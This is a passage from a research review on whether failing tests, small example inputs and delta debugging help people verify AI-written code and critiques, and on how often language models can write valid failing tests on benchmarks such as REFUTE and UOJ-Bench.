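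| Correct judgements (0–1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Total mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Only the pass/fail assistant improved correctness by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.001). The differences in time could be due to chance, but the tests didn't noticeably slow people down, even though the measured time included answering questions about them. Mental load, the sum of five ratings participants gave after each task, fell significantly with both test-based assistants. Confidence did not change significantly. With the plain assistant, people rated their confidence at 13.5 out of 20 and were right 40% of the time.

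These averages come from very few judgements. Figures of 0.84 and 0.64 can't come from 15 answers each, but they match 11 correct answers out of 13 and 11 out of 17, so participants apparently did not use the assistants equally often, although they were supposed to. If we use those counts and treat every answer as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the pass/fail assistant's gain runs from under 10 percentage points to nearly 70. A comparison this small will usually detect a gain only if it is about as large as the 44 points that Fakhoury and colleagues found. It could easily have missed a real benefit from the output assistant, and the 44-point gain may be partly due to luck.

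### Where the gain came from

A critic that supplies a failing test may help by sparing the reviewer the search for an input that exposes the bug. Four participants chose wrongly on the underscore task, and three of them had the plain assistant, which showed them no tests. One of the three ran none of the programs. The other two wrote their own tests but never tried an input that exposed the bug.

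Tests also helped people understand the task. Participants with the plain assistant struggled with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence", and one had to make up an example with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 1 before they could phrase a question about it. Participants with the other assistants could point to a test they already had. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that concrete tests gave people something to reason with and a starting point for their own tests. A reviewer who wrote the specification, or knows it well, would presumably gain less.

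But the experiment cannot separate the value of the tests from the value of hiding programs. Someone guessing at random has a 20% chance of picking the correct program from five, and a 25–33% chance from three or four. That difference is far smaller than 44 points, but hiding a program could matter much more to a participant who had already narrowed the choice to two.

A simulation by Fakhoury and colleagues gives some idea of what filtering can do alone. Instead of a human user, they used the benchmark's reference solution to answer every question about a test correctly. For GPT-3.5 on the benchmark used in the human study, the share of problems for which the chosen program was correct rose from 62% to 77% after two pass/fail answers. Nobody read any code, so all of that improvement came from filtering and ranking. The simulation started from 100 candidates per problem instead of five, so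 its 15-point gain can't simply be subtracted from the 44 points, but filtering might explain a good part of them.

An AI critic usually comments on one program, so it has nothing to filter. Its failing test shows what result the program gives, whereas with TiCoder's tests, people had to say what the result should be. This could make a critic's test more useful than TiCoder's. The researchers chose tests that caught only one or two of the four faulty programs, so participants had to find the bugs in at least two others without a test that exposed them.

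### Tests with the wrong expected result

Some of TiCoder's tests were wrong, so the researchers could see whether people noticed. Both tests for the underscore task expected a result that the task ruled out. One expected `text_lowercase_underscore("Hello_world")` to return `True`, despite the capital letter. Everyone who used the pass/fail assistant on this task correctly said the tests should fail. When the output assistant left the result blank, four of five people correctly filled in `False`, and one put `True`.

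People did worse on a less obvious case. For the missing-number task, the pass/fail assistant showed this correct test:

```python
assert find_First_Missing([1, 2, 4, 6]) == 0
```

Everyone who saw the test with its expected output of 0 agreed that it should pass. When the output assistant hid the 0, half the participants answered 3. They had found the first gap in the list and apparently forgotten that counting starts from 0. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted the test if its expected output had wrongly been 3.

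A critic's wrong test is therefore most dangerous when it contains a mistake that the reviewer is also likely to make. Asking reviewers to work out the expected result before seeing the critic's would make the two answers independent, but the output assistant's results suggest that reviewers would then make more mistakes of their own.

In TiCoder, a wrong answer about a test removed the correct program from the list, after which the participant could succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs was right. For this reason, Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip a test essential. On the product task, everyone judged the tests correctly, but two people who used the output assistant still failed to identify the correct program.

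### Watching a program run

A test gives one result at the end of a run. Live programming shows the values of a program's variables beside each line of code and updates them as the programmer edits. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people check AI-written Python.

The study's 17 participants were mostly students, with two professional engineers. Eight used an editor with the live display. The other nine could run the code with a button and add print statements, so they could see the same values, but with more effort. Everyone did two tasks, with ten minutes and five AI-written programs to consider for each. One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically, which none of the five programs did correctly. The other was to compute statistics from a table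 about dogs using the pandas library, and two of the programs were correct.

The researchers counted participants as successful if they submitted correct code, or if they ran out of time after correctly working out what was wrong. All eight people with the live display succeeded on both tasks. Of the nine in the other group, three accepted a faulty letter-pair program, and three ran out of time on the table task before they had finished checking. The difference on each task could be due to chance (*p* = 0.206), so the results suggest but don't establish Ferdowsi and colleagues' conclusion that the display leads to more accurate judgements.

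The effects on how people worked were clearer. On the table task, people with the live display spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that listed the AI's programs, compared with 30% for people without it. They also reported significantly lower mental load on four of five measures, including effort and frustration. Neither difference was significant on the letter-pair task. Participants said they learned little from reading code full of unfamiliar library calls, so they looked at the values instead. For the letter-pair task, they wanted code that would work on any string, and they cared more about how it was written. Overall time and confidence did not differ significantly on either task.

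The three people who accepted a faulty letter-pair program had been given an input that could expose the bug because it contained a tie. One of them never ran the code. The other two ran their chosen program on that input and still missed the bug, because nothing told them which pair was correct. One of these two also relied on an incorrect code comment stating that ties were broken alphabetically.

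Those two participants had run a counterexample without recognising it. A failing test would have shown them the correct pair beside the program's answer. Five of the eight people with the live display recognised the problem without such a test, by noticing from the intermediate counts that two pairs were tied.

### Older experiments with generated tests

Before language models could write tests, researchers studied test generators such as Randoop, which strings together random calls to a program's functions, and EvoSuite, which evolves a set of tests to exercise as much of the code as possible. These experiments are about a decade old, and the tools' tests differ from those a modern critic would write, but the results still show how people cope with tests they didn't write themselves.

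The largest of these studies, *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015), ran two experiments with 97 people in total. Some wrote tests by hand, while others had help from EvoSuite. The tool increased code coverage, the amount of code that the tests execute, by as much as 300%, but people did not find measurably more bugs.

How EvoSuite writes tests helps explain this null result. It runs the existing code and records the results as the expected ones. If the code has a bug, the buggy result becomes the expected one and the test passes, so the user has to notice that the expected result is wrong. The null result shows that people gain little from more tests if they must still work out the correct result themselves. It doesn't show that failing tests are useless, because these were not failing tests.

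*The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance* (Panichella et al., 2016) examined whether adding an explanation to the same kind of passing test would help. Thirty people, including seven professional developers, worked on two Java classes with five planted bugs each, for up to 45 minutes per class. For one class, the EvoSuite tests had automatically written comments describing what each test did and which conditions in the code it covered. The tests for the other class had no comments.

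With comments explaining the tests, people fixed a median of three bugs in one class and four in the other, compared with two in each class without the comments. Both differences were statistically significant. Because every participant had tests, the study can't show how much adding a test to a written explanation helps. The finding is a reason for an AI critic to keep its written explanation when it attaches a test.

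Only one of these older studies used tests that failed. Ceccato, Marchetto and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Test Cases Make Debugging Easier?*, asked people to fix four bugs in each of two Java programs and gave them a failing test for each bug. The programs had about 4,500 and 29,000 lines. The three experiments had 55 participants in total, who each had two hours per program.

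In the first experiment, 29 students fixed an average of 1.65 of the four bugs with Randoop's tests and 0.89 with handwritten tests, a significant difference. In the second, 15 researchers and professors fixed an average of 2.73 with either EvoSuite's tests or handwritten ones. Randoop's tests had less meaningful names, but they ran an average of only 117 lines of the program, compared with 676 for the handwritten tests. Ceccato and colleagues think this simplicity may explain the students' better results.

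Everyone in the study had a failing test, so the study can't measure how much such a test helps. It does show that a failing test is often not enough to get a bug fixed. The students knew that each test revealed a real bug and could run it as often as they liked, but they still failed to fix most of the bugs. A failing test can convince a developer that a bug exists without showing where it is or how to repair it. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject a critic's claim has an easier job than these students did.

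### How large the effect might be

The best available estimate comes from TiCoder, where correct judgements rose from 40% to 84%. This suggests that a critic's failing test can help a lot, but it doesn't reliably predict how much, because TiCoder also filtered the programs, the sample was tiny, and no participant in the comparison group received a written critique. A test would add less to a good critique that already named the input that matters, as some might.

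The estimate applies to short, self-contained functions with a clear task description, where a reader can work out the right answer for a small input. Similarly, outside ordinary programming, a study of the APEL system found that non-programmers who judged small example results were as accurate as database experts, at 75%. No comparable measurement exists for a change that touches many files, or for a test that needs a database and several stand-ins to run. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people may find it harder to judge tests for more complex code.

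The effect on reviewing time is even less certain. TiCoder's tests did not slow people down, but any code attached to a comment gives a reviewer more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomised trials of AI-written patches attached to review comments. In the first, a five-week trial in late 2024, reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if people viewed them without accepting or rejecting them. Engineers said they felt compelled to vet every patch before approving a change. The second trial kept the patches visible to the author but collapsed them for the reviewer, and reviewing time did not increase. A failing test may take less time to check than a patch, since it is usually shorter and the reviewer can run it, but nobody has measured the difference.

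A direct trial would show two groups of reviewers the same critiques, including some false claims, and give only one group tests, some of them invalid. It would need to be much larger than the TiCoder study. If reviewers judged half the claims correctly without tests and 60% with them, researchers would need about 390 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

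## How small and readable must the evidence be?

A valid failing test helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can see why its expected result is right, and that depends heavily on the size of the input. Suppose a program should return the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A faulty version makes one list of cat owners' first names and another of dog owners' first names, then returns the names on both. In a test on a university's full records, this version might return 212 names when the right answer has 209. The test is valid, but hardly anyone would check the 209 names by hand.

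Suppose a database has two students, Alice Jones, who owns a dog, and Alice Smith, who owns a cat. The program returns "Alice", but the right answer is an empty list because neither student owns both animals. A reader can see this without knowing how to program.

The example of the two Alices comes from *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* by Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2023), who built APEL, a system that automatically finds small databases like this one.

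### How APEL finds a telling input

APEL lets people who can't program decide which of several database queries answers a question written in English. The queries are in SQL, the standard language for databases. The system works in four steps:

1. **Candidates.** Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, produces up to 4,000 queries for the English question. APEL groups queries that give the same results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 most common groups as candidates. A candidate's share of the samples is its starting probability.
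2. **Search.** APEL looks for a small database on which the likeliest candidates return different results.
3. **Question.** An annotator sees the English question, the database and up to six results, and picks the right result or "none of the above". The annotator never sees any SQL.
4. **Update.** APEL raises the probability of candidates that return the chosen result and lowers the others. It asks each annotator up to three questions, stopping early if one candidate passes 90%.

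The update follows Bayes' theorem:

*new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the query is correct*

APEL never rules a candidate out completely, because annotators make mistakes. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that an annotator knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two results to choose from, that annotator is right 85% of the time. Suppose the faulty cat-and-dog query starts with a 60% probability of being right and the correct one with 40%. If the annotator picks the empty list, the correct query's probability rises to 79% (0.4 × 0.85 against 0.6 × 0.15). A second answer supporting it, on another database, raises it to 96%, and APEL stops.

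To choose a database, APEL estimates how much it would learn from the annotator's answer. This quantity is the expected information gain:

*IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(p′)]*

Here *i* is the database, *p* the candidates' current probabilities, and *p′* their probabilities after the answer. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and *E* is an average over the annotator's possible answers, weighted by their likelihood. The gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the expected uncertainty after the answer.

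If two queries are equally likely to be correct, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one is. An annotator's answer provides no information when both queries return the same result on the database shown. When the results differ, the answer provides the full bit if the annotator is never wrong, and about 0.39 bits if the annotator is right 85% of the time.

Large databases tend to expose more differences, so APEL limits the search to databases of at most 30 records and breaks ties in favour of the smallest. Its search method, which Zhong and colleagues call "fuzz-then-drop", generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and repeatedly removes 5% of its records at random. When a removal loses information, APEL tries up to 20 removals and keeps the best. It then picks the most informative version that is small enough, and deletes any tables and columns that no candidate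 mentions.

A critic that proposes a repair could use this search to find a small input on which the original code and the repaired code differ.

### What non-programmers achieved

Zhong and colleagues first tested APEL with a simulated annotator that always answered correctly. They used SPIDER, a collection of English questions with SQL answers written by database experts. APEL's databases held about 10 records in total for each question, compared with an average of 33,295 in SPIDER's sample databases. APEL chose the right query 91% of the time with its small databases and 86% of the time with SPIDER's, compared with 72% for Codex alone.

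One question about a small database was less informative than one about a full sample database, and after a single question APEL was right only 81% of the time. It overtook the single full-database question by asking further questions, which people could realistically answer.

The researchers then recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video, the students worked through 240 of the English questions, with databases that averaged about eight records.

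| Source of the query | Correct |
|---|---|
| Codex alone | 59% |
| APEL with one randomly chosen student | 67% |
| APEL with all the students' answers | 75% |
| SPIDER's original experts | 75% |

Individual students picked the right result only 72% of the time. APEL corrected some of their mistakes by combining several people's answers with Codex's starting probabilities. A reviewer who misjudges a single failing test has no such correction. The experts had written their queries without a list of candidates to choose from.

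The answer key may also favour APEL, because two of the researchers used APEL to write it and changed 61 of SPIDER's 240 answers. They kept the original answer wherever the English was ambiguous, and SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the changes. Some of the errors they found are easy to miss when reading SQL. For example, one expert's query for the youngest person returned only one name even when several people tied.

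A tool called RATest comes closer to a critic's failing test because it shows people a bug in a query they wrote themselves. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) describes its use in a database course with 169 students. If a student's query was wrong, RATest showed a small database with both the query's result and the right one. Students could choose to use it on five homework problems. On the two hardest, those who used it averaged 98.0 and 94.4 points out of 100, compared with 92.4 and 89.8 for those who didn't.

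More motivated students may have been more likely to try the tool. But students who used it on the hardest problem did no better than the others on a different kind of problem where it wasn't available, which suggests otherwise. Still, scores varied so much that chance could explain both gaps, so the paper's numbers don't fully support its conclusion that RATest "did add real value". A follow-up, *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022), can't settle the question because it dropped the group without examples after a pilot study. All 64 of its participants said they would like to see such examples in future.

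### Small inputs that still confuse people

The number of records is only a rough guide to how hard an example is to judge. To answer some of APEL's questions, students had to add numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456. If a bug in shopping basket code shows up with prices of 2 and 3, a critic should use those prices.

Random values can also be distracting. Early versions of APEL produced databases in which the United States was in Asia. Others were too small for the query to make sense, such as a table with one person or none when the task was to find the youngest. The researchers therefore copied values from real databases and favoured examples in which every part of the query affected the result. They also kept names unique where the original database did, unless APEL could find no informative database that way. Exposing the cat-and-dog bug requires that exception, since the bug appears only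 when two students share a name.

If a specification is unclear, choosing a different input won't fix it. In one case, the English question was how many friends Kyle has, but the database contained two students called Kyle. Some students working on the question spent a long time guessing what it meant. A critic that finds such a case should report the ambiguity instead of choosing an expected result and calling any other result a bug.

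The test code also has to be readable. In *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024), ten developers rated tests generated by a tool and then improved by a language model about as readable as tests written by developers, although the study was too small to rule out a difference.

### Cutting down a long failing input

A critic may discover a bug through a long input, such as a whole web page or a day's transactions. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, a method that shortens such inputs automatically. It removes large pieces first, then smaller ones, and keeps a shorter input only if the program still fails on it.

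Suppose a sorting function wrongly discards repeated numbers, and a test shows it failing on `[3, 8, 1, 5, 7, 3, 9, 2]`. Delta debugging would proceed like this:

1. It tries each half alone. The function sorts both correctly, so neither half will do.
2. It cuts the list into quarters. None fails alone, but the list without `[1, 5]` still fails, leaving `[3, 8, 7, 3, 9, 2]`.
3. The list also fails without `[9, 2]`, leaving `[3, 8, 7, 3]`.
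4. It tries removing single numbers. The 8 and then the 7 can go, leaving `[3, 3]`.
5. Removing either 3 makes the failure disappear, so it stops.

The function returns `[3]` for `[3, 3]`, which makes the bug obvious. Zeller calls such an input 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A 1-minimal input isn't always the smallest possible, because removing two elements together might preserve the failure. Using 139 automated tests, Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced the input that crashed the Mozilla browser from 95 user actions to three, and from 896 lines of HTML to one.

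A language model could try to skip this search and write a shorter input directly. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, tested this while developing a repair system called ReduceFix. They collected 200 faulty solutions to programming contest problems, each with an input that exposed the bug. The median input was over 1 MB. The model Qwen-Plus succeeded on 40% of the bugs when asked to shrink the input in one step. When it instead wrote a delta-debugging script for each problem, the scripts succeeded on 95%. They removed an average of 89% of the input, and one input of more than 3 MB shrank to three lines.

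Qwen-Plus is not a leading model by 2026 standards, and a newer one might do better in one step. But a script can test every deletion, while a model that shortens the input in one step has to guess whether the result will still cause the failure. Recent work keeps the testing and gives models more choice in what to try. For example, *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has AI agents reason about each program and save successful reductions as strategies for later use.

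Yang and colleagues also found that giving a model a long failing input can be worse than giving it none. Given ten attempts per bug, a small Qwen model repaired 20.0% of the programs without a test, 19.0% with the full failing input and 25.5% with the shortened one. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 repaired 66.5% without a test, 63.0% with the full input and 67.0% with the shortened one, so the short input barely helped it but the long one still made it worse.

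Shortening a failing input requires an oracle, a way to check at every step that the input still triggers the bug. The check is easy when the bug is a crash, but when the bug is a wrong value, the correct output usually changes with the input. ReduceFix runs a correct solution to the same problem and checks that its output still differs from the buggy program's. In code review, the old version of the program can sometimes replace that solution.

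The shortened input also needs to be checked again against the specification. *AutoDiDact* (2026), a newer reduction method, acknowledges that a test for whether the failure persists may accept malformed inputs. Tidying an input can also remove the failure. One ReduceFix script renumbered the points in a network from 1 upwards, and the failure vanished because the bug depended on large numbers. The researchers fixed the script by making it rerun the test after renumbering and undo the change if the failure had gone.

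Even the shortest input may need explaining. *SEDCoT* (2026) illustrates delta debugging with a string that shrinks to `\x03`, an invisible control character. Many reviewers would need a sentence explaining what it is and why the program should accept it.

### Asking about behaviour before showing the test

Meta's engineers often don't need to read a generated test. When a test passes on the old code and fails on a proposed change, Becker and colleagues first send the engineer a short chat message about the behaviour. They might write that an expression used to be true and is now false, and ask whether that is expected. If the engineer intended the change, they say so and nothing more is needed. They read the test code only if the change surprises them.

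An engineer can dismiss a false alarm quickly because the message arrives when they submit the change, while they still remember what it was for. Becker and colleagues report that dismissing one can take seconds and took no more than a few minutes in practice. They think even a false alarm is worth a closer look if the behaviour surprised the engineer, who may then understand the code better.

The wording can't make every change easy to judge. Becker and colleagues expect an engineer to need orders of magnitude longer to judge a change in the order of a few items in a large data structure than a switch from true to false. Their scoring rules therefore favour failures that an engineer could dismiss quickly. They reason that a team can tolerate about ten times as many false alarms per real bug when failures are that quick to dismiss, so it can report more of the bugs it suspects.

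An engineer in a hurry might also say that a real bug is intended behavior, and would then never see the test that could have changed their mind. The question works best for the author of a change, since another reviewer may not know what the author intended.

New code has no earlier behaviour to ask about, but a critic can still start by asking about a result, as APEL does. For the cat-and-dog query, the critic could show the two students and ask whether the query should return "Alice".

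## How often can a model produce a valid failing test for a real bug?

A critic has to find an input that makes the code fail before it can shorten that input or ask anyone about it. To measure how often models manage this, researchers give them faulty programs for which someone has already found a failing input. These measurements therefore exclude bugs that no test can demonstrate.

In most of the benchmarks, the model provides only an input, and the researchers' software supplies the correct expected output. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at finding counterexamples, but not that it can also write the expected output, which a code critic usually has to do.

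### REFUTE in early 2025

Sinha and colleagues released a benchmark of this kind, REFUTE, in February 2025. It contains 324 wrong solutions to problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The team wanted subtle bugs, so it prioritized programs that had passed all of the problem setters' tests but were later "hacked", meaning another person found an input that broke them. After those, it preferred programs that had passed many tests before failing one. The median program passed 17 tests.

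The team also removed programs whose bugs a model could expose by luck. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking read each problem, but not the faulty program, and wrote code to generate random inputs. The team discarded 58 of 403 programs because those inputs exposed their bugs within a minute per program. It discarded another 21 because their programmers had deliberately added code that fails only on one unlikely number, perhaps to attract hackers, who earn extra points.

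Each model received a problem and a faulty program, and had to write a script that printed one input that would make the program fail. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, succeeding on 8.9% of the programs, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 8.6%. Sinha and colleagues calculated from o3-mini's contest rating and the problems' ratings that it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. They did not have the model solve them, so the comparison is approximate.

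Even when o3-mini was given a correct program alongside the faulty one, it found counterexamples for only 9.3% of the faulty programs. Letting models run code also made little difference. With up to ten runs per problem, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 5.8% to 8.6%, but o3-mini fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. Running code did reduce the number of DeepSeek-R1 submissions that failed validation, from 45 to none.

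Sinha and colleagues also told the models to search for a counterexample. Each model wrote a generator of random inputs and a slow, simple solution to the problem, then looked for an input on which the simple solution and the faulty program gave different outputs. On average, 35% of the problems ended with a false counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own simple solution was wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 could compare the faulty program with a correct solution instead, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, higher than any model managed without that help.

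### Scores in 2026

REFUTE's published scores are for models from around the start of 2025, and newer models do far better on a similar task. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on UOJ-Bench, a collection of wrong programs submitted to a contest site called the Universal Online Judge. Each of its 1,046 hard programs had passed the site's standard tests before somebody found an input that made it fail. GPT-5.5 found such an input for 77.0% of these programs and Claude Opus 4.8 for 67.1%. Each model had one attempt per program and couldn't run code.

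The most comparable programs in REFUTE are those that contestants had hacked, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 broke only about 4% of them. Part of the difference may come from the choice of programs, since Deng and colleagues don't describe filtering out bugs that random inputs expose. But UOJ-Bench is still hard for weaker models. Under the same conditions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model from 2026, broke 10.9% of the hard programs, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025, broke 20.1%. Most of the improvement since REFUTE therefore probably comes from better models.

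Other benchmarks choose their wrong programs differently, so comparing success rates between them is risky. *CodeHacker* (2026) targets submissions on which a benchmark's own tests and the contest's official tests disagree. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) takes 200 wrong submissions for each problem and sorts them into three levels of difficulty.

Deng and colleagues also recorded where attempts failed. On the hard UOJ-Bench programs, the results were:

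| Step | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered an input for the faulty program | 89.1% | 75.3% |
| Script ran, when the model offered one | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Input was allowed, when the script ran | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Program failed, when the input was allowed | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| Broke the program, out of all programs | 77.0% | 67.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower mainly because it judged about a quarter of the faulty programs to be correct and so didn't try to break them. When it did try, it succeeded about nine times in ten. Both models rarely produced forbidden inputs, partly because contest problems state exact limits.

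Both models did even better on faulty solutions to problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, a competition for school students. GPT-5.5 produced failing tests for 92.0% of the programs for the harder problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 87.6%. Most of these programs had failed the official tests, so their bugs were probably easier to find. But the problems were recent, so they were less likely to have been in the models' training data.

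A small model can partly catch up if it can run code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke 10.9% of the hard UOJ-Bench programs without a sandbox for trying its tests, and 31.5% with one. Deng and colleagues then trained it with rewards for working counterexamples, and the resulting model, Arbiter, reached 50.7%. They estimate that Arbiter's output costs less than half a cent per program, compared with about 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8. At Arbiter's price, a team can afford several attempts per program, and repeated attempts raised the small model's success rate both before and after training.

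Most of Arbiter's allowed inputs were small enough for a person to look at. Depending on the set of programs, 66–89% were under 1 KB, but 7–24% were 1 MB or more. Some of the bugs make a program too slow, and exposing them can require a very large input.

### Getting the expected result right

To write a complete test, a model must also work out what the code should have returned. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured the two abilities separately and then together. For a test with input *x* and expected result *y*, they checked two conditions:

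*faulty code's result for x ≠ correct code's result for x*

*y = correct code's result for x*

The attack rate is the share of tests that meet the first condition, which is that the input exposes the bug. Output accuracy is the share that meet the second condition. A valid failing test meets both conditions and uses an allowed input.

One example is a function that should return the next palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. The faulty version works only for multiples of 10. A test that expects 121 for the input 120 has the right expected result but misses the bug. A test that expects 131 for 123 is a valid failing test. A test that expects 132 for 123 uses an input that exposes the bug, but its expected result is wrong because 132 isn't a palindrome.

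Prasad and colleagues' hardest set contained 170 faulty Python programs written by small language models. Each program passed between 50% and 95% of the available tests, so its bug affected only some inputs. In one condition, a model read only the task and wrote any valid test. In the other, it also saw the faulty program and had to write a test that would break it. They also trained some models for the second condition with a method they call UTGen.

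| Model | Request | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any test | 21.8% | 39.8% | 9.0% |
| | Breaking test | 40.6% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| | Breaking test, after training | 41.4% | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Any test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| | Breaking test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| | Breaking test, after training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Any test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
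| | Breaking test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| | Breaking test, after training | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | Any test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| | Breaking test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

Asking the small models for a breaking test barely helped overall. Qwen2.5 7B found more inputs that exposed the bug, but it got the expected result wrong more often, so its share of valid failing tests rose by only about one percentage point. Prasad and colleagues think these errors increased because inputs that break a program tend to be awkward cases, where the correct result is harder to work out. The faulty program may also have misled the models about the correct result, since they were shown it only when asked to break it.

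The larger models mostly avoided this trade-off. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o were slightly more accurate when they had to break the code, and their shares of valid failing tests at least roughly doubled. DeepSeek-V3 lost about five points of accuracy, but its share still rose from 17.8% to 33.3%.

Even so, many of the tests whose inputs exposed the bug had the wrong expected result. Only 61% of GPT-4o's bug-exposing inputs came with the right one (33.3% divided by its attack rate of 54.5%). In the other 39%, the expected result may match the faulty program's output, in which case the test passes and the bug goes undetected. If it doesn't match, the test fails, but the program would have to produce a different wrong result to pass.

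UTGen builds its training examples from problems that already have a correct solution. A language model alters the solution to introduce a bug and then proposes test inputs. UTGen keeps the inputs for which the two versions give different outputs and takes the expected output from the correct version. The language model also explains why that output is right, and UTGen trains the test writer to give such an explanation before its answer. This training improved both measures for all four trained models, and the trained Qwen2.5 32B slightly outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

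A model can also check a test's expected result by calculating it several times. When Prasad and colleagues used generated tests to repair programs, they had the model calculate each expected result eight times and kept a test only if more than half of the answers agreed. Using tests from the trained Qwen2.5 7B, the model repaired 37.5% of a larger set of 325 programs with this vote and 26.2% without it. Voting can correct slips in calculation, but a model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer every time.

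These figures come from models available by early 2025. The UOJ-Bench results suggest that the attack rate would be much higher today, but they don't measure output accuracy, because the judge supplied the right answers.

### Tests that treat the bug as correct

A model has particular trouble with the expected result when it takes the faulty code as its guide. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, give an example from a widely used Java library. A method called `StringUtils.equals` should compare the contents of two pieces of text, even if the program stores them in different ways. The faulty version returns false when one is an ordinary string and the other is a `StringBuilder`, a type for text that a program is still assembling. Given the correct code, a language model wrote a test that required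 the two copies of "abc" to be equal. Given the faulty code, the same model wrote this:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The model picked an input that exposes the bug but recorded the code's wrong output as the expected result. The test therefore passes on the faulty code and would fail on a corrected version. EvoSuite's tests also record the code's current output as the expected result, by design, but a language model can sometimes infer what the code was meant to do.

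Zhao and colleagues don't count how often models make this mistake. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which models wrote substantially fewer bug-detecting tests when given faulty code than when given correct code. They name misleading code as a major reason.

Their own experiment shows that branch coverage, a common measure of test quality, can't reveal the problem, because a test can run a faulty line and still treat its behavior as correct. They had 11 language models, two of them with reasoning switched both on and off, write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model wrote one set of tests from the correct version of a method and another from the faulty version. A set caught the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the correct version and failed on the faulty one. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests covered more branches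 also caught more bugs, with a strong correlation of 0.86. The correlation was weak when they worked from faulty code.

The prompt supplied the method with its surrounding code and asked for unit tests, but didn't ask the model to look for a bug. A critic told to look for bugs may be less likely to treat the code as correct, and a description of the task can help it further. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Hossain and colleagues in which documentation helped models infer the intended behaviour of code that might contain bugs.

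### Real bugs with the repair in view

A model has much less to guess when it can see how a developer repaired a bug. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, using 29 past bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a test for each bug, given a description of the bug and up to three documents found by a simple keyword search. The search covered the patch, the surrounding code and related test files. A test counted as a success if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one.

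Gemini's tests exposed 20 of the 29 bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests exposed five (17%). With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate is wide, about 51% to 83%, but the difference between the two rates is too large to attribute to chance.

The comparison doesn't show that the model is better at testing than people, because the model knew where the bug was and how somebody had fixed it. Developers had written the existing tests before the bug came to light or without it in mind. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fair contest would give human testers the same information. They also expect the model's advantage to disappear without the patch and description, but report no result for the 29 bugs under that condition.

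Code coverage doesn't explain the difference. Across the whole study, including 23 tasks without a known bug, the human tests executed 84.8% of the lines and Gemini's executed 88.5%. Gemini's tests were also longer, averaging 31 lines compared with just under ten, so a reviewer would have more to read.

Even with this help, a model's expected result may be disputable. One of the functions, from the video downloader youtube-dl, converts the times in a subtitle file to seconds. Gemini guessed that the bug affected times starting with a decimal point, and wrote a test that requires `.5s` to give 0.5. Vathana and colleagues describe `.5s` as malformed input. If they are right, the function could reasonably reject it. A reviewer would have to check the rules for that subtitle format to decide whether the test is valid.

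The result is most relevant to bugs that someone has already reported. A bug report describes what went wrong and often what should have happened, so the model mainly has to turn it into a test that reproduces the bug. Many AI coding systems work on such bugs. Prasad and colleagues contrast their task with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair bugs that users have reported on GitHub. A model that tests new code has no report and must first discover that something is wrong.

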